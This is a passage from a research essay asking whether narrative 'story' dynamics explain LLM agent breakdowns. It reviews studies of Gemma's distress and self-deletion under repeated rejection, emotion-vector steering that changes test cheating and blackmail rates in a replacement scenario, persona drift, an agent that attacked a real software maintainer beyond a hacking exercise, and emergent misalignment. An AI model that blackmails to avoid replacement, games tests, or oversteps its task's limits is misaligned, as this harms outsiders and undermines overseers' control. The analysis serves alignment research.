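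Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, offers a formal definition of simulation that could make this comparison exact. Simmons calls it causal abstractive simulation, and illustrates it with a language model that simulates a fair coin. An observer believes that a coin starts in a state that will make it land heads or in a state that will make it land tails, with equal probability. The observer asks the language model to "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin", and interprets the output "Heads" as heads and "Tails" as tails. The model simulates the coin for this observer if:

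M_O(Pr_O) = τ_O(M_L(Pr_L))

The left side gives the probabilities of heads and tails in the observer's own model of the coin. On the right, M_L(Pr_L) is how often the language model produces each output, and τ_O is the observer's rule for translating outputs into heads or tails. The two sides will rarely be exactly equal, so Simmons also defines an approximate version, which requires the distance between them to be less than a chosen limit, ε.

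Simmons measures the distance as half the sum of the absolute differences. If a model writes "Heads" 51% of the time and "Tails" 49%, the distance from a fair coin is only 0.01. But if the program that runs the model always picks the most likely word, every toss comes up heads and the distance is 0.5. A model that writes "H" and "T" also fails until the observer extends the rule to cover those outputs.

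Suppose that 70% of comparable stories end in ruin and 30% in recovery, while agents' runs are split evenly between the two. The distance is 0.2, so the frequency commitment fails if the limit is 0.1. The coin example also shows why the method of picking words should be fixed in advance, since always picking the most likely word could turn a slight tendency towards ruin into certain ruin.

The definition is still far from covering a plot. A coin has only two results, but a plot would need a causal model of how a setback leads to an accusation and an accusation to a collapse. The translation rule would also be much easier to abuse. Counting "H" as heads is harmless, but someone who could keep widening the meaning of "collapse" could make any transcript fit the plot.

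Simmons's example also leaves out interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the system. The observer chooses among the same three prompts whatever the coin's state, so the language model only has to match the coin's overall frequencies, not any particular toss. An explanation based on a story and one based on a habit of strengthening demands could predict the same rate of ruin and both pass this test. To distinguish them, researchers would have to change something, such as the wording, and check whether the endings change as the plot requires.

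Each worked example is also only one prompt and one reply long. An appendix suggests splitting a conversation into turns and scoring each one, but the observer would then need to know the right probabilities for the next event after every possible history.

### A four-cell experiment

One experiment could test the wording commitment against two mechanistic accounts. Researchers would take transcripts from 20 runs in which the agent wrongly believed that its supplier had failed to deliver, and stop each one before the agent tried to close the business. They would write a flat and a dramatic version of each history, with the same facts and errors. Then they would add either a message correcting the false belief, saying that the goods arrived at 2 p.m. and are in the storeroom, or an irrelevant message of the same length. The goods would really be in the storeroom in every case.

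The same program should write both versions of the history, so that neither is the agent's own prose, and the versions should be equally long. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that some earlier studies of text added to a model's input did not compare it with irrelevant text at least as long.

The agent would then continue for 200 messages. Only failing to stock the machine in that time would count as a breakdown, whether the agent's messages were polite or furious. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the pattern each account predicts in its pure form. The story column represents the claim that drama prevents recovery.

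| History | False belief | Story | False belief as cause | Self-conditioning on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Kept | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Flat | Corrected | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Dramatic | Kept | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Dramatic | Corrected | 50% | 30% | 50% |

The story and false-belief accounts disagree in two of the cells. If an agent with a dramatic history learns that its goods have arrived, the story account predicts that it will often fail anyway, while the false-belief account predicts that it will usually go back to work. If an agent with a flat history still believes that its goods are missing, the story account predicts that it will usually go back to work, while the false-belief account predicts that it will often fail.

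The self-conditioning account predicts no difference, because all four histories contain the same errors. But a badly run experiment could also find no difference, so the experiment also needs a fifth group of agents whose histories contain no errors. Sinha and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their running-total task and called it healing the history. Researchers should compare the healed group with the agents whose false belief they corrected, because an agent with no failed attempts in its history would have little reason to hold that belief.

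The healed group should do better, though perhaps only if the model does not reason before it answers, since Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in reasoning models. The difficulty of each step may also matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that a model could keep an accurate count when it only had to add one at each step, which is easier than updating a running total. Anyone who applies self-conditioning to a shop should therefore say beforehand which steps are hard enough to show the effect.

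Real agents may not match any column. Breakdowns might, for example, become more common only among agents with both a dramatic history and a false belief, which would mean that drama matters only while the agent still thinks something is wrong. Defenders of each account should say in advance whether this result would support their account. Even a perfect match with the story column would show only that dramatic wording prevents recovery. The test of direction would also be needed to show that a plot was responsible, and not just the tone.

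### How many runs it would take

Suppose that agents break down 50% of the time with dramatic histories and 30% with flat ones. With 100 runs in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068

The true difference of 0.20 is about 2.95 standard errors. The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. By the usual approximation, the experiment has about an 84% chance of producing a significant result.

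Backlund and Petersson ran each model only five times. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, calculates how often chance alone would divide the breakdowns so unevenly. With five runs per group, four breakdowns against none, or five against one, would be just significant at the 5% level, with a probability of 4.8%. Five against none would be clearly significant. No other split would be significant, and even three against none has a probability of 17%. If the true breakdown rates were 50% and 30%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 4% of the time.

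Refuting a commitment can take more runs than supporting it. Suppose a defender predicts that flat wording will reduce breakdowns by at least 10 percentage points, and half the agents break down in each group of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −14 to +14 points, which includes a 10-point reduction, so the result doesn't refute the prediction. Ruling out a 10-point reduction would take nearly 200 runs per group, even if half of each group broke down again.

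With 100 runs per cell, five from each of the 20 transcripts, the four-cell design provides 200 flat and 200 dramatic histories. That is enough for the main comparison, but the design is less good at detecting a combined effect of drama and a false belief. If the breakdown rate were 50% with both and 30% in the other three cells, the experiment would have only about a 57% chance of detecting that effect. Doubling the number of runs would raise this to about 85%.

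This would be expensive but possible. A full Vending-Bench run took 5–10 hours and about 25 million tokens, so 400 runs would use around 10 billion. Continuing a saved transcript for 200 messages requires only a tenth as many messages as a full run. A bigger obstacle is that newer models rarely break down in this simulation. If the two groups broke down in 5% and 3% of runs, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 1,500 runs per group, so an older model or a harder simulation might work better.

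### What defenders have accepted in print

None of the story account's developers has accepted all six commitments. Marks and colleagues come closest to accepting inheritance, since they think simulated narratives remain anchored in the text a model learned from. But they don't say how often a narrative should lead to a particular ending, or what result would count against the idea. They do say what would count against the persona selection model, which is a different claim.

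Their narrative explanation of the coin-toss result is also a retrodiction, and they offer two other explanations that fit it. The model itself might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits might leak into everything the model writes.

Other writers have accepted looser versions of some commitments. Shanahan and colleagues' example of a chatbot that plays the rejected lover in a love triangle implies that the genre affects what happens next, without indicating how often. Janus's observation about mistakes in stories implies that the slip comes before the change of genre.

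*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a forum essay based on the simulator account, made a bolder claim about direction, that a well-behaved character would inevitably turn into its opposite. Its author later withdrew the claim of inevitability in a comment, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as endlessly repeating a word. The revised claim is probably more accurate, but the theory then fits both Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outrage and o3-mini's repetition unless someone says how often to expect each.

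The critics demand blind coding, the wording test and matching frequencies. Defenders could reasonably reject the demand for matching frequencies, because developers use post-training to change how often a model does things. They would find it much harder to reject the wording test, because the claim that each dramatic message makes further drama more likely implies that there would be less drama if the earlier messages were calm.

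### Why the simulator account would survive

Even if all six tests contradicted the story account, they would not refute the simulator account, because it doesn't require a plot. A simulated shopkeeper's temperament and false belief could still explain the failure, and a flat history might not prevent it.

Suppose that someone gives the simulator account a probability of 80%, and thinks that the story account has a one in four chance of being true if the simulator account is. The story account then has a probability of 20%, the simulator account without the story account has 60%, and 20% is left for neither. If an experiment rules out the story account and fits the other two possibilities equally well, the probability of the simulator account becomes:

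0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%

It falls by only five percentage points. It would fall further for someone who had accepted the simulator account mainly because it seemed to explain the vending transcripts.

Of the six commitments, inheritance matters most to the wider theory. If a base model did not escalate when continuing transcripts in which its post-trained version did, the breakdowns would probably come from post-training, and a theory about predicting text would explain less of what agents do. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could make models less like simulated characters, but they had not noticed their persona model becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

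## Whether dramatic wording causes breakdowns or only accompanies them

Several experiments published in 2026 come close to the wording test, which compares agents whose histories differ only in tone. Researchers have made models write distressed messages by rejecting their answers, trained the distress away, increased it by changing a model's activations, and replayed an agent's history with some facts altered.

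These results can support the story account only if the researchers changed the plot, meaning the order or direction of events. Changing only the character the model plays or that character's mood isn't enough, because a panicky character or a desperate mood might make an agent behave worse without any plot.

### A robot that quoted HAL 9000

Another famous transcript shows why experiments are needed. *Butter-Bench* (2025) has a language model control a small household robot through an extended version of the program behind Vending-Bench. In one run, the battery was running low and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not get the robot to dock with its charger. Futurism's *Robot Meltdown* quotes the log, in which the model wrote that the system had "ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS". The model also asked technical support for a robot exorcism, and for its last words it borrowed a line from HAL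 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The line from HAL almost certainly means that fiction in the training text supplied some of the wording. But nobody varied the conditions in this run to test their effect, and a robot that can't dock will run out of power whatever it writes. The transcript is compatible with the claim that a story shapes only the wording, but it can't support a stronger one.

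Readers also placed the log in several genres. Futurism compared it to a Douglas Adams novel. In a discussion under the forum post *LLM robots can't pass butter*, one reader called it the model's own *Waiting for Godot*, and someone replied that the phenomenon should be named after Marvin, Adams's gloomy robot. The *Godot* comparison fits o3-mini's businesslike repetition at least as well. If the same label suits both a robot demanding an exorcism and a shopkeeper calmly announcing the next day, we can learn very little from it about how either will behave.

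### Distress under repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) deliberately elicited dramatic wording from models so they could count how often it occurred. They gave nine models a task, then repeatedly rejected the answer and asked for another, over three to eight turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary requests or questions as simple as the capital of France. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A plain apology scored 1 or 2, strong negative emotion scored at least 5, and incoherent despair scored 9 or 10. They collected 4,000 replies from each model. When a second model rescored 260 replies, 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

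Only Google's models showed much distress. More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average distress score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, although the user only repeated, in neutral words, that the answer was wrong.

The user supplied no threats, deadlines or villains, so Gemma's own dramatic wording may have fueled its frustration. But each turn added both another upset reply and another failure to Gemma's input, and a model that responded only to the number of failures could show the same rise. Someone could separate the two by replacing Gemma's upset replies with calm ones that contain the same wrong answers, then rejecting those answers as before. If Gemma's frustration still rose from 1.5 to 5.5, its earlier wording would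 not be the cause.

The scores also measure language, not useful work. Soligo and colleagues mostly found self-criticism, along with a few refusals. In one, Gemini Flash said it would no longer respond to messages saying only "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Refusing to continue is closer to a breakdown than self-criticism is, but it may also be sensible if the puzzle has no solution.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extended the procedure to 20 turns and gave Gemma a way to act on its distress by telling it in the instructions that it could issue a command to delete itself. Gemma sometimes issued the command after repeated rejections, but never did in a control condition without them.

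The command resembles Chekhov's gun, so the control tests whether mentioning it is enough to make the model expect a tragedy. If it were, some of the control conversations should have ended in deletion too. None did, so the rejections were necessary. A defender of the story account could reply that a tragedy needs setbacks as well as a gun. The experiment can't rule that out, because none of the rejections suited a different kind of story.

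Shah's *Gemma Gets Help* describes the same line of work, with 75 conversations in each condition and separate measurements of frustration and self-deletion. Measuring them separately matters because, as a commenter on the forum version of *Gemma Needs Help* pointed out, becoming emotional and doing something destructive seem to be two different phenomena. The commenter was unsure how to disentangle them. One could start by comparing conversations with the same number of rejections to see whether the calm-sounding ones end in deletion less often. A difference would still be only a correlation, but finding none would make it hard to argue that the wording causes deletion.

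### Base models, post-training and a cheap remedy

Soligo and colleagues also ran an approximate test of whether a base model escalates like its post-trained version. Base models do not reliably answer in a chat, so the researchers gave each model the beginning of a reply to continue. They took 20 of Gemma's upset replies and cut them off where the emotional language began. They also cut the ten replies to number puzzles after 20 tokens, while the text was still neutral. Claude Sonnet paraphrased every beginning so that Gemma would not be continuing its own style. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued each beginning 50 times.

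The three base models showed roughly similar levels of distress. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. From neutral beginnings, the post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. The percentages come from only ten beginnings, so one or two unusual puzzles could account for much of the gap between 6% and 2%.

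This result is mixed for the story account. Base models can write despairing replies without any post-training, which is what we would expect if the despair comes from the pretraining text. On questions that were not number puzzles, 14% of the OLMo base model's continuations showed high frustration. But if a defender had predicted that a base model would escalate at least half as often as its post-trained version, the prediction would have failed for Gemma, whose base rate of 2% is a third of its post-trained rate of 6%. It would have held for Qwen and OLMo, but only because post-training had removed most of the distress.

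The pretraining text therefore seems to make distress possible, while post-training largely determines whether it appears. Results from Google's later models support this. Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, tried to provoke a newer version and did not succeed, even though its pretraining text presumably still contains many tragedies.

Soligo and colleagues also reduced frustrated replies using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one of each pair more likely and the other less likely. Training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The effect extended to questions unrelated to numbers. Training only on calm replies did not work.

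Gemma did as well after the retraining as before it on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. Those tests don't show whether its distress had been harming its work, because nobody repeatedly rejects the model's answers in them. A more relevant experiment would give both versions the same solvable puzzles, reject their first five attempts at each, and count how many each version then solves. If the retrained version solved more, Gemma's distress, or something else the training removed, would be a cause of failure.

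To collect calm replies for the training, the researchers had added reassurance to the user's messages. In three-turn conversations, this lowered Gemma's average frustration from 4.3 to 2. The puzzles and the rejections stayed the same, but the added text changed more than the tone. It told the model that it was naturally calm, which describes a character. It also told the model that proving a puzzle impossible would count as a win, which changes the goal and gives an agent with an impossible task less reason to despair.

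The study's best evidence for the claim that dramatic messages keep an agent from recovering comes from an experiment with extremely frustrated replies. The researchers cut the replies off 200 tokens before the end and had the models continue them. No model consistently calmed down. Even the retrained Gemma, which almost never became highly frustrated on its own, remained so in 38% of continuations.

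The study has two weaknesses. A long, furious beginning usually contains more failed attempts than a short, neutral one, so the tone and the number of failures again changed together. The researchers also counted a model as recovering if its language became calmer, whereas a vending agent recovers by restocking the machine. Calm language doesn't guarantee that kind of recovery, since o3-mini stayed calm throughout its worst run and never recovered.

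Retraining changed a character's temperament, and possibly its mood, but not a plot. It seemed to change more than word choice. Retraining only six layers near the middle of the model worked almost as well as retraining all of them, while retraining only the later layers, closest to the output, did not. Soligo and colleagues also found weaker signs of negative emotion in the retrained model's activations, even when it was reading highly frustrated text.

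### Steering towards desperation

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a more direct way to change a mood. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of activations typical of each emotion, which they called an emotion vector. The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. When the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels.

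In programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt. It peaked when the model considered cheating, for example by writing a shortcut that worked only on the test cases, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. To test whether the vector caused the cheating, the researchers steered the model by adding vectors to its activations. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

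Steering had the same effect on blackmail. In a set of scenarios where an AI email assistant learns it is about to be replaced, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering the model toward desperation raised that rate, and steering it toward calm lowered it. The forum post *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports a similar result for Gemma 3 12B, using a direction from calm to desperate.

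These experiments are good evidence that something like a mood can affect what a model does. They also suggest that cheating doesn't require dramatic wording. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated amid outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased the "desperate" vector, cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical, so dramatic wording can't have caused the cheating in those cases. Outbursts might still affect an agent that isn't being steered, since steering is only one way to produce the behaviour.

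The composed cheating complicates the wording test. A flat account of missing deliveries, mounting fees and unanswered emails might activate the "desperate" vector almost as strongly as a furious one, because the facts are bad either way. If agents with flat histories then broke down just as often, a defender of the narrative-escalation explanation could say that the rewriting had changed the words but not the mood. Researchers could check this by measuring the vector while the model reads each version. If it were much less active for the flat version and breakdowns were just as common, that defense would fail.

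Blackmail and cheating also differ from breakdowns. A blackmailer is still pursuing its goal, and usually needs to plan well to succeed. The behaviour closest to self-defeating came from steering with the "angry" vector. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed its target's affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten them with.

*Emotion and authorization steering*, another forum post, reports that steering with an emotion vector moved one model's rate of cheating between 4% and about 44%. Steering with a vector associated with authorization also changed the rate substantially. Desperation may therefore be only one of many internal changes that affect cheating.

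A mood that grew steadily worse over hundreds of messages would fit the story account fairly well. But Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to representing Claude's. An agent might still seem to have a lasting mood, because it rereads the transcript at every step, which could activate the same vector again. If so, the mood would depend on the transcript, and a summary in neutral language might remove it.

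*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that these vectors affect a model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. This matters for breakdowns because an agent that declares its business dead has stopped pursuing its goal. The steering experiments show a model choosing worse ways to reach a goal, but not giving one up permanently.

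Steering a model towards desperation changes how much desperation there is, not the plot of a story. To test whether plot matters, researchers could give every agent the same total amount of steering but vary the order. They could steer some agents from calm to desperation, as in a tragedy, and others from desperation to calm, as in a story of redemption. If the first group closed its businesses more often over the whole run, order would matter. But that might be because the most recent mood has more influence than earlier ones, so the researchers would also need to give both groups an equally calm final stretch before measuring how they ended.

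### Drifting away from the Assistant

A change of character is easier to confuse with a plot, because characters in stories often change. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to how closely a model is playing its default Assistant persona. They describe the model's position along this direction as somewhat fragile. Users can push a model away from the Assistant end with certain prompts, and some ordinary conversations do so without anyone trying.

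This direction could help separate two explanations of breakdowns that are otherwise hard to tell apart. Suppose researchers limited how far an agent's activations could move from the direction's Assistant end while the agent ran a vending machine. If agents break down because the Assistant gives way to a more panicky character, the limit should prevent many of the breakdowns. If the plot alone can cause a breakdown, even when the character stays honest and competent, the limit should make little difference.

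Lu and colleagues studied how a persona drifts in conversation. Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) looked for drift in agents during long programming jobs. They collected 57 real sessions from volunteers who had used Claude Code or Codex. At various points in a session, they copied the model's input, added an unrelated question to the copy and recorded the answer. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session.

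One question was about the model's favourite programming language. In a new chat, a model would typically say that it had no preferences. After hours of programming, it might choose Python and explain why. A judge, also a language model, scored each answer from 0 for drifted to 3 for fully like an assistant. The researchers compared the real session with meaningless filler text of the same length and structure:

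drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

If a model scored 2.8 after the filler and 2.1 after the session, its drift would be 0.7. The filler controls for length, so a model that got worse only because the input was long would show no drift.

On one long session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30. Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly instead of building up as a story would. When the researchers shuffled the real session or replaced it with an unrelated one, the model's answers changed by about as much as they had with the original.

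Of these experiments, the shuffled sessions come closest to manipulating a plot, because a plot depends on the order of events. A threat after a reconciliation makes a different story from a threat before it. If the drift had come from following a story, shuffling should have weakened it. Instead, almost any real programming work seems to have been enough to change the model's manner.

Still, this evidence comes from programming sessions, few of which have a plot that shuffling could disrupt. A stronger test would use Claude 3.5 Haiku's emails to its supplier, with the angriest moved to the beginning and the politest to the end. The dates and deadlines would have to be changed to fit the new order, so that the agents weren't merely confused. If agents continuing the shuffled correspondence escalated as much as those continuing the original, the build-up would not be driving the escalation.

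The size of the drift is uncertain too. The main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points over the full set of sessions, but when Ding and colleagues used judges from five model families, some judges' scores showed drift in the opposite direction. The combined figure was only about 1% of the scale. Ding and colleagues had more trust in comparisons between models, which were more stable, and in measures that needed no judge. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, so the drift has not disappeared across the board as models improved. In the 23-model comparison, every model also read a session that Claude had written, and how far each would drift after reading its own work is unknown.

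Drift did not necessarily make an agent perform worse. Ding and colleagues had three models make the next tool call in a programming task. The models filled in the details of the call more accurately after the long Claude session than after an equally long GPT session from an unrelated task. Ding and colleagues attribute this to useful information in the session, such as file paths and error messages, rather than to the drift. But when they provided no tools and asked for only a single command, several models wrote much longer answers, and the Anthropic models often broke the required format.

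A model can therefore stop sounding like the Assistant and still do its job, at least for one step. This counts against using tone to measure breakdowns, and against the idea that leaving the Assistant persona is enough to cause one.

A reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. It described the model as an AI assistant without preferences and included an example of a correctly formatted answer. On other formatting tasks, a similar insertion that did not mention the persona worked just as well, so the reminder may have helped by interrupting the session rather than by restoring the persona. Researchers who try to rescue a vending agent by telling it to stay calm will need to compare that with a similar message that doesn't mention staying calm, because any new message might help.

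Another natural interruption occurs when the program replaces an agent's history with a summary to save space. This happened 169 times in the 57 sessions, and drift changed by an average of only −0.03 points. Whatever had altered the model's manner either survived the summary or came back almost immediately. This doesn't settle what would happen to a desperate agent, since nobody controlled the tone of the summaries.

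### An incident replayed with different facts

The most useful method for testing these explanations comes from an incident that was not an emotional breakdown. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The target was a simulated network, but the model could also reach the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

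Mythos 5 pursued its task with far too much determination, rather than panicking or giving up. Its behavior was closer to that of the over-eager agents Jha and colleagues studied than to Sonnet's when its vending business closed. The incident is relevant because Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. An obvious explanation is that it attacked a real person because it mistook them for a fictional one.

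In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident. They took the summary of the agent's history from just before the attack and added statements suggesting or making clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued the task for up to 50 turns, while another program made up realistic replies to its tool calls so that it could not reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

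With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 such statements. It usually stopped only when given a section telling it not to attack as well as the statements, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

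If Mythos 5 had attacked because it took the maintainer for a fictional character, learning that the maintainer was real should have made attacks less common. The result counts heavily against that explanation. It also agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people more often when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic sorted runs by what the model had written, which can't establish a cause, whereas AISI changed what the model was told and kept the rest of its history the same.

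In many of the experiments, Mythos 5 kept describing the maintainer as simulated, so someone could still defend the explanation by arguing that it did not believe the added statements while it was working. However, its reasons were poor. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this sort, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

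They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete the task. On that view, the fiction excused the attack but didn't cause it. They acknowledge that their evidence about the motive is indirect, because they don't know the details of the model's training. Their replays were also simulations, as a model could correctly suspect, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected this too often.

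A wider test supports the same conclusion. In 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Such an agent seems to have too little restraint, rather than being confused about whether its victims exist.

The replay changed a fact about the setting, not a character, a mood or a plot, so it doesn't show whether a vending agent is following a tragedy. But it suggests that asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out. Five other models in the replay also frequently attacked after saying, in answer to a separate question, that an attack would harm real people. A vending agent might similarly deny that it was writing a drama while continuing to write one, or agree that it was in a drama because the question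 suggested it. The wording of the question also mattered, since the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

None of these experiments changes only the tone of an agent's history and then counts how often the agent stops doing useful work. AISI's method would make that comparison fairly easy, because researchers would only have to rewrite a summary, not hundreds of messages. They could start with a flat summary of Haiku's dispute with its supplier, add dramatic phrases a few at a time, as AISI did with its statements about the maintainer, and see whether breakdowns become more common.

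## Whether the persona theory has predicted results in advance

The story account has not been tested directly, but its defenders can argue that other evidence supports the wider theory behind it. This is the persona theory, the view of Marks and colleagues that training changes which character a model plays. The best evidence comes from experiments in which training a model on something narrow seemed to change its whole character. These results fit the theory, but they would support it more strongly if someone had used it to predict them.

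### Emergent misalignment

*Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, released in February 2025 and later published in *Nature*, reports the best-known of these results. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user, apparently a novice, asked for simple code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning the hole. When the researchers then asked about other topics, the model often answered normally, but sometimes it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or chose leading Nazis as its ideal dinner guests. The researchers called this spread from one bad habit to many kinds of bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

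The effect depended on what the code implied about its author. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), one of the coauthors, explained that training on secure code produced no misaligned answers, and that training on insecure code produced almost none if the users had asked for it, for example because they were teaching a security class. The insecure code was the same whether or not users had asked for it, and only the requests differed.

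Evans offered an explanation along the lines of the persona theory. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to slip a security hole into a novice's program, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Nothing in the data counteracts this, because no example shows the assistant behaving well. If the user had asked for the hole, a helpful assistant would supply it.

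One of *Nature*'s referees preferred a simpler explanation, that the training had removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues replied that they had compared their model with one trained to accept such requests, and the two behaved very differently. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless ones.

The size of the effect varies widely. Betley and colleagues, in their replies to the referees, cite a follow-up by Chua and colleagues in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on insecure code. But one referee pointed out that on a set of 48 extra questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers around 3% of the time or less. A commenter under *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper, made a similar complaint about Qwen-2.5, which gave misaligned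 answers only 4–6% of the time in the cleanest tests. The commenter thought the higher figures came from hand-picked questions or from making the model answer in the format of its training data.

Betley and colleagues replied to the referees that the exact rate mattered little, since a model that tells a user to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it rarely does so. That is a good reason to worry about the effect, but a theory of its cause should also help explain why one model shows it half the time and another hardly ever.

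### What people expected beforehand

Betley and colleagues preregistered 48 extra questions, fixing them in advance to show that the effect was not limited to the eight they had used while developing the experiment. They did not predict the effect itself, which they had found by accident.

The effect surprised outside experts too. The researchers surveyed them before publishing, and according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, their answers showed that it was highly unexpected. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in mid-2026, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans described the survey as small and said he was not aware of any theory or argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

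One supporter of the simulator account disagrees, and argued in a long 2026 essay that the effect had been obvious more than a year in advance, quoting one of their own earlier posts as proof. In that post, the writer warned that a base model has already learned deceit, flattery and manipulation from human text, so reinforcement learning will make a model do more of whichever trick earns a high score. This is a real and sensible prediction, but it concerns training that rewards a bad behaviour and produces more of the same behaviour. The surprise in 2025 was that training on one bad behaviour produced quite different ones, which the quoted passage does not mention. The writer also conceded that nobody guided by the simulator account had found the effect first, although the experiment would have been easy to run a year earlier.

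### Old bird names and Hitler's favourite composer

Evans's team later found a stranger example when they trained a model on about 200 exchanges in which a user asked for the name of a bird and the model gave a 19th-century name that is no longer used. The model then behaved as though it were living in the 19th century. It named the electric telegraph as a recent invention, said that the United States had 38 states, and expressed views about women typical of that time.

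This result was also an accident. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team had been investigating some odd findings and was not trying to create a Victorian. He added that some models show the effect and others do not, and that the team does not yet know why.

A related experiment came closer to a test. After seeing narrow bad behaviour spread, the team asked whether a model could become misaligned without any bad behaviour in its training data. They wrote about 90 harmless facts that together fit only Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, and trained a model to give them as its own answers. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views, which were not in the training data. The researchers had the idea before they saw the result. However, Evans said that they adjusted the set-up to get the experiment to work, so if it had failed at first, they would probably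 have tried again rather than given up the idea. The experiment shows that the effect is possible, which was its purpose, but it did not test a prediction that could easily have failed.

### Giving the model an innocent reason

If a model becomes malicious because malice best explains its training data, supplying a better explanation should prevent the change. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. During training, researchers add an instruction such as "writing insecure code is fine here", so that the model can learn to write the code without becoming the sort of character who would sabotage someone's program. They remove the instruction after training.

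The technique is a practical success for the persona theory, although the original experiment had already shown that a legitimate request removes most of the effect. Evans told 80,000 Hours that models trained this way seem almost fully aligned when asked ordinary questions, but the misalignment can return when a question resembles the original training data. The same happens when researchers dilute the bad data with good data. In one experiment, most of the training data was normal recipes, but every recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

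This is awkward for the usual explanation of emergent misalignment. Evans suggested that a model becomes broadly malicious because a person who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would be very strange, and hardly appears in the pretraining text. Someone who is malicious only about the sea would be just as strange, yet the model learned to play that character without much trouble. A defender of the theory can say that the model learned two ordinary characters, with the sea as the cue for switching between them. This predicts that the model will be malicious in many ways once the sea comes up, and advice about stealing cargo is very different from a poisoned recipe. But if a model can either change its whole character or keep a second one for certain cues, the theory's defenders have to specify in advance how much good data produces each result.

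### Good and bad AIs in the pretraining data

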